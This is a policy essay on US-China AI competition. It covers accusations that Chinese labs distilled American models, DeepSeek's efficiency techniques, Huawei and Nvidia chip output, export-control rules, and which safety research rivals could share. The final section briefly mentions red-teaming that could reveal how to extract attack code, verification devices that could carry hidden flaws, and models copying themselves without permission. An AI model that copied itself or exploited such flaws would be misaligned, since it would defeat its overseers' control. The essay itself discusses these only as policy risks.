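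Distillation therefore lets a developer with few chips benefit from someone else's. The American company has already used the compute needed to train the stronger model, and it uses a little more to generate each answer. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute for anyone" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. This reverses the imagined trade of Chinese data for American chips, because the valuable data goes from the United States to China, along with some of the benefit of American chips.

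A developer can't copy a whole model this way because it doesn't get the parameters, which Toner says probably fill several terabytes for a leading model. It usually doesn't see the probabilities the stronger model assigned to other possible words, which contain more information than the answer alone. It also still needs chips to run the finished model for its users.

Distillation is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns best from its own attempts. Another model's answers can show it how to begin, but the developer must then use its own chips to generate and grade huge numbers of attempts. Interconnects adds that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes a weaker model worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand.

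### The accusations against six companies

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, accused three Chinese developers of distilling its models in violation of its terms. It counted about 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax. In April the White House accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic accused Alibaba as well.

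The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then published a joint advisory on 8 September. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and Caixin Global (2026) give the main allegations:

| Company | Allegation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024, partly for its R1 model |
| Moonshot AI | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models |
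| Alibaba | Used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Collected written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Took reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had taken. They said only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns.

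China's Commerce Ministry had already answered similar charges against Moonshot after the company released its Kimi K3 model in July. In a statement translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry says there is no evidence that Chinese companies relied on distillation, and points out that Chinese models came out very soon after the American ones they had supposedly copied. It also accuses Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies distil Chinese models. After the September advisory, the ministry called the new charges unfounded and threatened to retaliate against any measures based on them, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

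The ministry is right that American developers borrow too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American companies were building products on Chinese open-weight models. But the developers of those models publish them for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The documents Reuters found also cast doubt on the ministry's denial. In one paper from April 2025, Alibaba researchers describe using OpenAI's models to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

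Chinese officials were more flexible in private when American officials raised the subject with regulators in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property. It made no concrete commitments. A Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law clearly defines distillation, so American companies had lobbied their government instead of suing.

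American companies were divided over distillation. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July that called it an essential technique and asked for narrow legal remedies instead of sweeping restrictions. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed the letter. The companies on both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who trains a model.

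### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough data from Claude to matter. Together they took between about 150 and 400 billion tokens, according to Interconnects, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's post-training used only about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model, but that count covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and the agencies also accuse DeepSeek of using three other companies' models.

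These numbers measure how much the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. A researcher could measure the improvement by training the same model with and without the American answers. Without such a comparison, the best evidence comes from how developers build models. Later in 2026, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that American answers help most at the start of post-training, especially in a field that is new to the developer, such as advanced physics. The developer still has a lot of work to do after that, and the effect shrinks as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training. The strongest model is also often not the best one to collect answers from.

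Lambert also doubted that Claude Fable 5 had affected Kimi K3, because of their release dates. In the September advisory, the agencies accuse Moonshot of using Fable 5 to train K3. The agencies may have records that outsiders haven't seen, so it is hard to say who is right.

Several other specialists doubt that distillation is the main explanation. The AI researcher and blogger Beren (2026) thinks distillation gives models a very good start in learning to reason, but that Chinese developers wouldn't slow down much without it. Toner finds strong evidence that these developers use distillation, but thinks it is unlikely to be the main factor. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, reaches a similar view in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), citing the original methods that Chinese developers publish and American researchers recognise.

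There is therefore a strong case that Chinese companies distilled American models, but a much weaker one that this explains most of their progress. After visits to most of China's leading AI developers in 2026, the technology blog Interconnected concluded that independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled because they lacked good data of their own. In its view, developers inside large technology companies had less need to distil because they could draw on other parts of the business. But the charges against Alibaba suggest that even a company with hundreds of millions of customers may want answers from American models.

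### Where a Chinese advantage may be real

Interconnected found "no data advantage" in China for frontier language models but made an exception for fields such as manufacturing and supply chains. China had about five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024. Its manufacturers are also starting to use humanoid robots, and Unitree, the largest known maker, said it built more than 5,000 in 2025. According to Chan, local governments have helped set up sites where people operate robots to record training data.

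There is some evidence that such recordings improve models. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), by the Shanghai company AgiBot and its partners, describes one of the larger sites, where people guided 100 robots through 217 tasks from homes, shops, offices, restaurants and factories. The site covered about 4,000 square metres and produced over a million recordings, totalling nearly 3,000 hours. Models first trained on these recordings performed 30% better on average than models first trained on Open X-Embodiment, an earlier international collection. AgiBot and its partners ran the test themselves, but they used real robots and included unfamiliar situations.

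Experiments also support the suspicion that models learn little from repetitive robot work. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Tsinghua University, used more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks such as pouring water. Robots did better in unfamiliar places when their training data covered more rooms and objects. Adding demonstrations with the same object in the same room hardly helped after a certain number. Two million factory robots may therefore provide less useful data than a few hundred people recording chores in different homes.

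American companies can collect that kind of data too. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist said it had trained a robot model on more than 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces around the world, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. That is about 90 times as much as AgiBot's collection, though AgiBot's is only one of many in China and the two companies' hours may not be equally useful. Chan also says Google DeepMind and the American start-up Physical Intelligence have some of the best robot models. He expects China's advantage to lie in building robots in large numbers. That could later become an advantage in data if the robots do varied work and send back what they record.

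The other candidates are weaker:

- **Vehicles.** China has a huge market for cars with cameras and driver-assistance software. But Waymo and Tesla, both American, are widely regarded as the leaders in self-driving technology.
- **Video.** ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has video data at least as good as Google's, in the view of Interconnected. That would make the two countries roughly equal, and the videos belong to ByteDance rather than to Chinese developers in general.
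- **Medical records.** China's government has built a national database of genetic and medical data and can give researchers access without asking each patient. ARI thinks such databases are probably already training biomedical models, but it doesn't cite a model that is better as a result. Sheehan's warning about inconsistent hospital records also applies here.
- **Labelling.** American companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay programmers and other professionals to write and grade examples for AI developers. China has no comparable industry, and one team told Interconnected's author that the Chinese suppliers it tried were too unreliable to be worth the time. China could fix this fairly easily, because a labelling business needs little capital or special technology.

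### Beijing's plans for data

The Chinese government has recognised many of these weaknesses, and in 2023 it set up the National Data Administration to make more of the country's data available. The *Three-Year Action Plan for "Data Factor of Production ×" (2024–2026)* (CSET, 2026) treats data as an ingredient of production like land, labour and capital. By June 2025 China had more than 35,000 "high-quality" datasets totalling over 400 petabytes, according to Liu. That is about 8,000 times the size of HPLT 3.0, so most of it is probably images, video and measurements from machines rather than text. The total is a poor guide to the data's value for AI, for the reasons Sheehan gave in 2019.

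The administration has since concentrated on particular industries. It worked with 26 government departments to choose 104 pilot projects, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). In June 2026 it issued a plan for industrial datasets, an April draft of which is available in English as CSET's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026). The USCC notes that these programmes, together with China's exchanges for buying and selling data, target the kinds of data that remain scarce.

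The results are still uncertain. Data sales totaled only about 4 billion yuan ($552 million) by mid-2025. MLex's *China data regulator weighs industry proposals on AI, data infrastructure* (2026) reports that participants at an August 2026 meeting between Liu and seven Chinese companies asked for shared public data for robots and common standards. These requests suggest that they did not yet have good access to the country's industrial data.

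### Why data cannot pay for chips

Even where Chinese data is valuable, American companies would have trouble buying it. Chinese firms must classify their data, keep certain kinds in China and seek approval to move it, as Cory (2026) told the USCC. The Chinese government requires prior approval to export datasets that affect national security, the economy, social stability or public health, according to ARI. These categories could easily include the large collections of factory, mapping or medical data that an American developer would be most likely to want.

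Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has barred Americans from selling bulk sensitive personal data to Chinese buyers. It applies, for example, to genetic data on more than 100 Americans and to health or financial records on more than 10,000, even if the seller has removed the names. Americans can hire a Chinese supplier that would have access to such data only under strict security requirements. The rule doesn't stop American companies from importing Chinese data, but it shows that Washington, like Beijing, now treats large collections of data as a security risk.

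Tesla had video from its cars in China and access to American chips, but legal restrictions in both countries kept it from using them together to train its driving software. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said in January 2025 that China wouldn't let the company send the video abroad and the US government wouldn't let it do the training in China. Tesla had to use videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet.

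A deal between the two governments could in principle remove these obstacles, but it would be hard to design. China would have to release data that it guards for security reasons, and the United States would have to release chips that it withholds for the same reasons. If the deal broke down, Washington could stop selling chips, but China couldn't take back data that American companies had already copied. American developers can also download some Chinese data for free, without offering chips in return. AgiBot has published its recordings, and Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that contain much of what they learned from Chinese text.

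## 2025 and 2026: how far the American chip lead reaches

Any trade of American chips for something from China depends on what the chips are worth, and in January 2025 many investors began to doubt their value. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best. A month earlier, DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million to train the model on which R1 was built. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors wondered whether developers needed so many of its chips.

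### How DeepSeek saved compute

The underlying model, V3, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months, using 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, the price of the hardware and, as DeepSeek stated, its earlier research and experiments. If each H800 cost $30,000, for example, the cluster would have cost about $61 million. The fair comparison is with the cost of other final training runs, such as Olmo 3's $2.75 million, not with a company's whole budget.

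DeepSeek saved the most by leaving most of the model idle at any moment. V3 is a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the eight with the highest scores. (One more expert handles every token.) Only 37 billion parameters therefore work on any one token, and the usual formula for training compute gives

$$C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

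operations. With all 671 billion parameters active, the total would be 18 times as large, and pretraining would have cost nearly $100 million instead of $5.3 million. The saving isn't entirely free, since a fully active model of that size would probably be better. A router can also send nearly everything to a few favourite experts, which wastes the rest. DeepSeek dealt with this by lowering an expert's score slightly whenever it had too much work and raising it when it had too little.

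DeepSeek also compressed the data that a model keeps in memory while it processes and generates text. For every earlier token, a standard model stores a long list of numbers in each layer so that it doesn't have to process the token again. V3 stores a list of 576 numbers instead of 32,768, and can reconstruct the long list from the short one. For a document of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the lists take up about 7 gigabytes across the whole model instead of 400. An H800 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so this makes the finished model much cheaper to run.

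DeepSeek also sped up training by doing much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and by having the chips exchange almost all their data while they were calculating, which largely made up for the H800's slow connections.

Turning V3 into R1 took little extra compute, which DeepSeek later said cost about $294,000. R1-Zero, the version trained without worked solutions, tended to mix languages and was hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that DeepSeek therefore started again, training on a few thousand readable examples before using reinforcement learning. It then trained the model on a selection of its own answers and other material, such as writing tasks, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make it helpful and harmless.

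### Had the controls failed?

Many people concluded that they had. A company restricted to inferior chips had produced a model comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the shortage may even have helped by forcing its engineers to use computing power efficiently.

Others argued that compute still limited what DeepSeek could do. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 and was legal to sell to China until late 2023, so V3 is good evidence that the 2022 threshold was badly chosen, but weak evidence about the stricter rules that replaced it. V3's training also took about as much compute as older formulas predict. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. This calculation checks the compute used and not the model's quality, so it mainly shows that the reported number is believable.

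DeepSeek's experience supports this second view. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek later tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

A developer with ten times as many chips can also use DeepSeek's published methods, so efficiency doesn't cancel an advantage in compute. But it does lower the compute needed to reach any particular level of ability. If a certain level is dangerous, chip controls can delay Chinese developers but probably can't prevent them from reaching it.

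### China's share of the world's compute

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that could do as many operations per second. Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records and Chinese production, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at only about 5% at the end of 2025, compared with about 25% for Google alone. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and smuggling may explain much of the difference between the two estimates. Epoch AI's best guess is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's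 compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese totals based on verified clusters as lower bounds because much of the infrastructure is hidden.

China's computing clusters are also smaller, at least those that outsiders can measure. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

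### Huawei against Nvidia

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, and Epoch AI has compared the two in detail. The speeds in the table are for Huawei's Ascend 950 series and Nvidia's B300. Huawei's memory figure is for the 950DT, the better-equipped of the two versions in the 950 series.

| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
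| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Trillions of 4-bit operations per second, per chip | 2,000 | 13,500 |
| Memory speed per chip, terabytes per second | 4 | 8 |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each does nearly seven times as much arithmetic on average, so the total computing power of Nvidia's output is about 26 times as large. Huawei's newest chip does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

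Manufacturing is one reason. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, can't buy EUV machines, so it has to build up fine patterns through repeated exposures on older ones. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has 0.2 random defects per square centimetre, a piece with an area of $A$ square centimetres has no defects with probability $e^{-0.2A}$. That is 26% for 6.65 square centimetres, roughly the size of the processor pieces in Huawei's 2025 chip, and 45% for 4 square centimetres, roughly the size of those in the Ascend 950. Epoch AI suspects that Huawei made the processor pieces smaller for this reason.

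Memory is the tighter limit for now. Before the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. It estimates that half of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year use slower memory, and that only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Even that number may be optimistic, since *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, and that Huawei hadn't named the source of what it was shipping.

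Chinese memory production should grow quickly, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this to close the gap. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's would be the ratio of their memory supplies multiplied by the ratio of the compute each gets from a gigabyte:

$$73 \times 2.7 \approx 200 \text{ in 2026}, \qquad 11 \times 9 \approx 100 \text{ in 2028}.$$

Huawei is forecast to get much more memory by 2028, but Nvidia's chips are expected to improve so much that the gap only halves. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's. These forecasts rely on company roadmaps and analysts' guesses about factories, but Epoch AI finds a gap of more than 20 times even at the ends of its estimated ranges.

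Huawei does better at connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans groups of 8,192. But in groups that large, chips far apart have to share connections, so performance depends heavily on software. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which most AI engineers already know.

Huawei's chips are better suited to running models than to training them, because generating text depends heavily on memory speed. At an assumed price of $20,000, the 950DT would match a $40,000 B300 in memory speed per dollar. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to serve its users, but has no plans to train on them. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't meet demand, even as it brought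 the training version of its next chip forward by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

### Money and electricity

American companies also have far more money to spend. According to the website *US vs China*, which cites Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures overstate the difference because they omit state funding and what large companies spend from their own profits. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports that Goldman Sachs expected Chinese internet companies to invest $70 billion in data centres in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that by May of that year, AI companies worldwide were spending nearly $1 trillion a year on equipment and buildings. Chinese companies are unlikely to close the gap soon through sales, because China's six leading AI firms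 earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

Electricity is China's clearest advantage in infrastructure. In 2025, China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar power, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage, according to Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and solar panels average far less than their rated power over a year, but the difference is still very large.

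Plentiful power lets China tolerate inefficient chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11%, measured by electricity use. The same ownership data give about 5% measured by calculations, so Chinese-owned chips seem to use roughly twice as much power as the world average for the same work.

Cheap power saves little money compared with the cost of building a data centre. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, and its computers can draw 170 megawatts. Running them all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $119 million. Halving the price would save $60 million a year, or about 1% of the construction cost. Speed is a greater benefit, because a Chinese developer that has chips can plug them in quickly, while American data centres may wait a long time for a grid connection. Serious power shortages in the United States could therefore leave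 some of its chips idle and shrink its lead. But even with ample electricity, Huawei can't build more chips than its memory supply allows.

### The gap between the best models

The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American developers made every model that set a new high on it, and Chinese models reached the same scores an average of seven months later. The shortest delay was four months and the longest 14. Its estimates for some models from 2025 show how loosely scores follow training compute:

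| Model | Country | Released | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January | $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November | $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 145 |

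Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored within about two points of it, using less than a hundredth of the compute. The American compute figures are speculative, and none includes the experiments behind a model. Even so, a large advantage in training compute gave American developers a lead of months, not years. American developers also publish some of their methods and sell access to their models, so Chinese developers can learn from both.

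More recent comparisons suggest an even smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence measured it at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported that it was around 3% by October. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study of eight layers of the AI industry for the research firm Rhodium Group, rated American and Chinese models as equal.

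A percentage gap is hard to interpret, however. If one model gets 90% of questions right and another 87%, the second scores about 3% lower but makes 30% more mistakes. Test scores also don't reflect how many people a country can serve, or how many AI agents its companies can run at once. Both depend directly on chips, and may matter more as AI does more of the work of building the next models.

### Chips as a bargaining counter

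In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits, and China still could not buy them. The rule also introduced controls on the parameters of some advanced models. After chip companies and foreign partners protested, the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement took 18 months.

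In April 2025, the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip the company had designed for China after the 2023 export rules. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed, but its memory is faster, so it is good at running trained models.

China applied its own pressure that same month. In response to new American tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which foreign manufacturers of cars and weapons need. In July the Trump administration reversed its decision on the H20. According to SemiAnalysis, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that Washington had to let Nvidia resume sales to get the Chinese shipments moving again. The two governments had therefore exchanged access to chips for access to minerals, not data. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, and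 they don't include data among their eight layers.

The dispute grew in late September, when the United States extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, which covered even some foreign products containing small amounts of them. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended the new blacklist rule and lowered some tariffs, but the restrictions on AI chips stayed in place.

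On 8 December, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, with the US government to take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip that Washington had ever allowed China to buy (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). A January 2026 rule put the decision into effect by replacing the presumption of refusal with a case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit. Sellers had to show, among other things, that exports to China wouldn't reduce the supply for American customers (Epoch AI, *AI chip components documentation*).

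In January, Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that H200s were not permitted, and the Chinese government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Shipments were still stalled months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. Analysts expect domestic companies to supply 90% of China's AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

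### Selling or withholding

Supporters of selling American chips to China argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia improves its software partly by working with leading developers, who expose problems by pushing the chips to their limits. If Chinese developers have to use Ascend chips, Huawei gets that help instead. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, called a Chinese shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Sales to China would also help pay for American research. But Nvidia doesn't seem short of money, since its data-centre sales were very large even in a year when its official exports to China were largely paused.

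Opponents of the sales reply that China lacks chips more than anything else. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, so a million of them would provide more compute than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. McGuire argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up without help. The sales might also leave American developers with fewer of the fastest chips, because high-bandwidth memory is scarce everywhere and two H200s contain nearly as much of it as one B300, a much faster chip.

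The case for selling American chips to China depends largely on whether they would replace Huawei's or add to them. Huawei can currently sell every chip it makes, so H200s would mostly add to China's total. Withholding them therefore makes sense, since it does little to increase Huawei's sales. The argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology will become stronger if Chinese memory production grows enough for Huawei to need more customers, and by then Chinese engineers could be accustomed to Huawei's software. For now, according to Epoch AI, they still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

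Beijing's push for self-reliance weakens both the case for selling chips to China and any bargain that uses them as an incentive. The Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying H200s while Huawei's chips were in short supply, so it seems willing to accept slower progress in exchange for independence. An American offer of chips in return for safety commitments would therefore be worth less to Beijing, which would have to make the commitments, than to DeepSeek or Alibaba. Memory or chipmaking machines might tempt Beijing more because they would strengthen China's own industry, but that is also why Washington has the most reason to withhold them.

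### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, a gap that the Bureau of Industry and Security had recognised in 2023. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule to close the gap, effective three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that, by then, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips had gone to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

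The rule applies worldwide. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined performance score above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which stops an operator from splitting a large customer's work among several sites to stay under the limit. The rule also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

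The Commerce Department exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, because it considers them less of a threat. That distinction may be hard to enforce for a company such as ByteDance, which both recommends videos and trains large language models.

Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now require a licence too, whoever the data centre's customers are, because the chips might end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. Trade records show why Malaysia is on the list. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling.

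The new rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model parameters. It doesn't ease any limits on China. The bureau announced it just as Trump was setting off to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

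## 2025 and 2026: what safety work rivals can share and how promises could be checked

While Washington tightened its chip controls, several writers argued that the two countries' different strengths gave them reason to work together. Some wanted more trade, and others wanted joint work on safety.

### Trade or safety

ICAS mainly supports trade and technical exchange. American multinationals employ 1.7 million people in China, more than 45% of them in manufacturing, and companies such as Tesla and Apple use AI to manage production. ICAS argues that these companies need good data from their Chinese factories, and that Chinese firms are unusually skilled at applying AI in factories and homes. This is a better case for Chinese data than the older argument about shopping records, because the buyers already operate in China. But it gives American developers no reason to test their models more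 carefully. ICAS says less about safety, and it argued in 2024 that Chinese research was too weak to pose an AI threat to the United States. That claim is hard to defend now that Chinese models trail American ones by only months.

The experts in Zhu's article want different kinds of cooperation. Eric Chan of Cyberport, a technology hub in Hong Kong, wants companies to collaborate on everything from computing and data to applications, and thinks that "decisions should be commercial". Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, says Chinese discussions of AI are more often about manufacturing or power systems, while American ones are more often about large models and catastrophe. He still sees a common interest in safeguards, because both countries have powerful models and any highly capable model could add to military, cyber and biological dangers.

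Castro wants the two countries to work together on safety while they keep competing in business. He would leave self-driving cars to national regulators, since a car that malfunctions in Shenzhen hurts nobody in San Francisco. For dangers that cross borders, he proposes shared records of AI incidents and joint "red-teaming", in which researchers try to make a model do something harmful. The governments began a modest form of incident sharing in September 2026, when they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

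Castro says that none of this work requires trust. That seems too optimistic about red-teaming, because a team that finds a way to get attack code out of a rival's model has also learned how to attack with it. Companies in the same country also find it difficult to test each other's models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

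### A test for sharing safety research

Some safety research is much less risky to share than the rest. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that before two rivals cooperate on a project, each should ask whether it would:

- make the world's most capable AI more capable still, including at dangerous tasks
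- improve the rival's AI relative to its own
- reveal secrets about other sensitive technology
- give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software.

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks would have done well on this test. Americans benefited from them too, because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

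**Verification methods** are fairly well suited to cooperation between rivals, because a way of proving how much compute a training run used doesn't make the model any better. The risk comes from building and using these methods. An engineer who helps design a monitoring device could give it a hidden weakness that lets one side cheat, and an inspector in a data centre could learn about its security systems. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the technology in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

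**Shared standards** mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. A common definition of an "AI incident", for example, would let the two countries compare their reports. The danger is political, because governments and companies often try to shape international standards to favour their own products.

**Evaluations for biological risk** are much harder to share. Experts testing whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen have to know which steps attackers find most difficult, and that knowledge is useful to an attacker. The techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model can also improve it. For example, asking models to "think step by step" greatly raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. Even a numerical score could give someone trying to build a dangerous model a target.

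Better hardware may eventually make such tests easier to share. Some Nvidia chips can create a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. One country could then test another's model without seeing its parameters or revealing the test questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected simple versions to be available soon but warned that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

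Bucknall and colleagues don't assess training methods that make models more reliable as a separate area, but they mention a well-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. This makes harmful answers rarer but also makes the model more useful, which is a drawback when sharing the method with a rival. A method that kept AI agents from making mistakes on long tasks would have the same drawback, since the rival could use the improved agents for business or war. A narrower method that only stopped a model from copying itself without permission would be easier to share.

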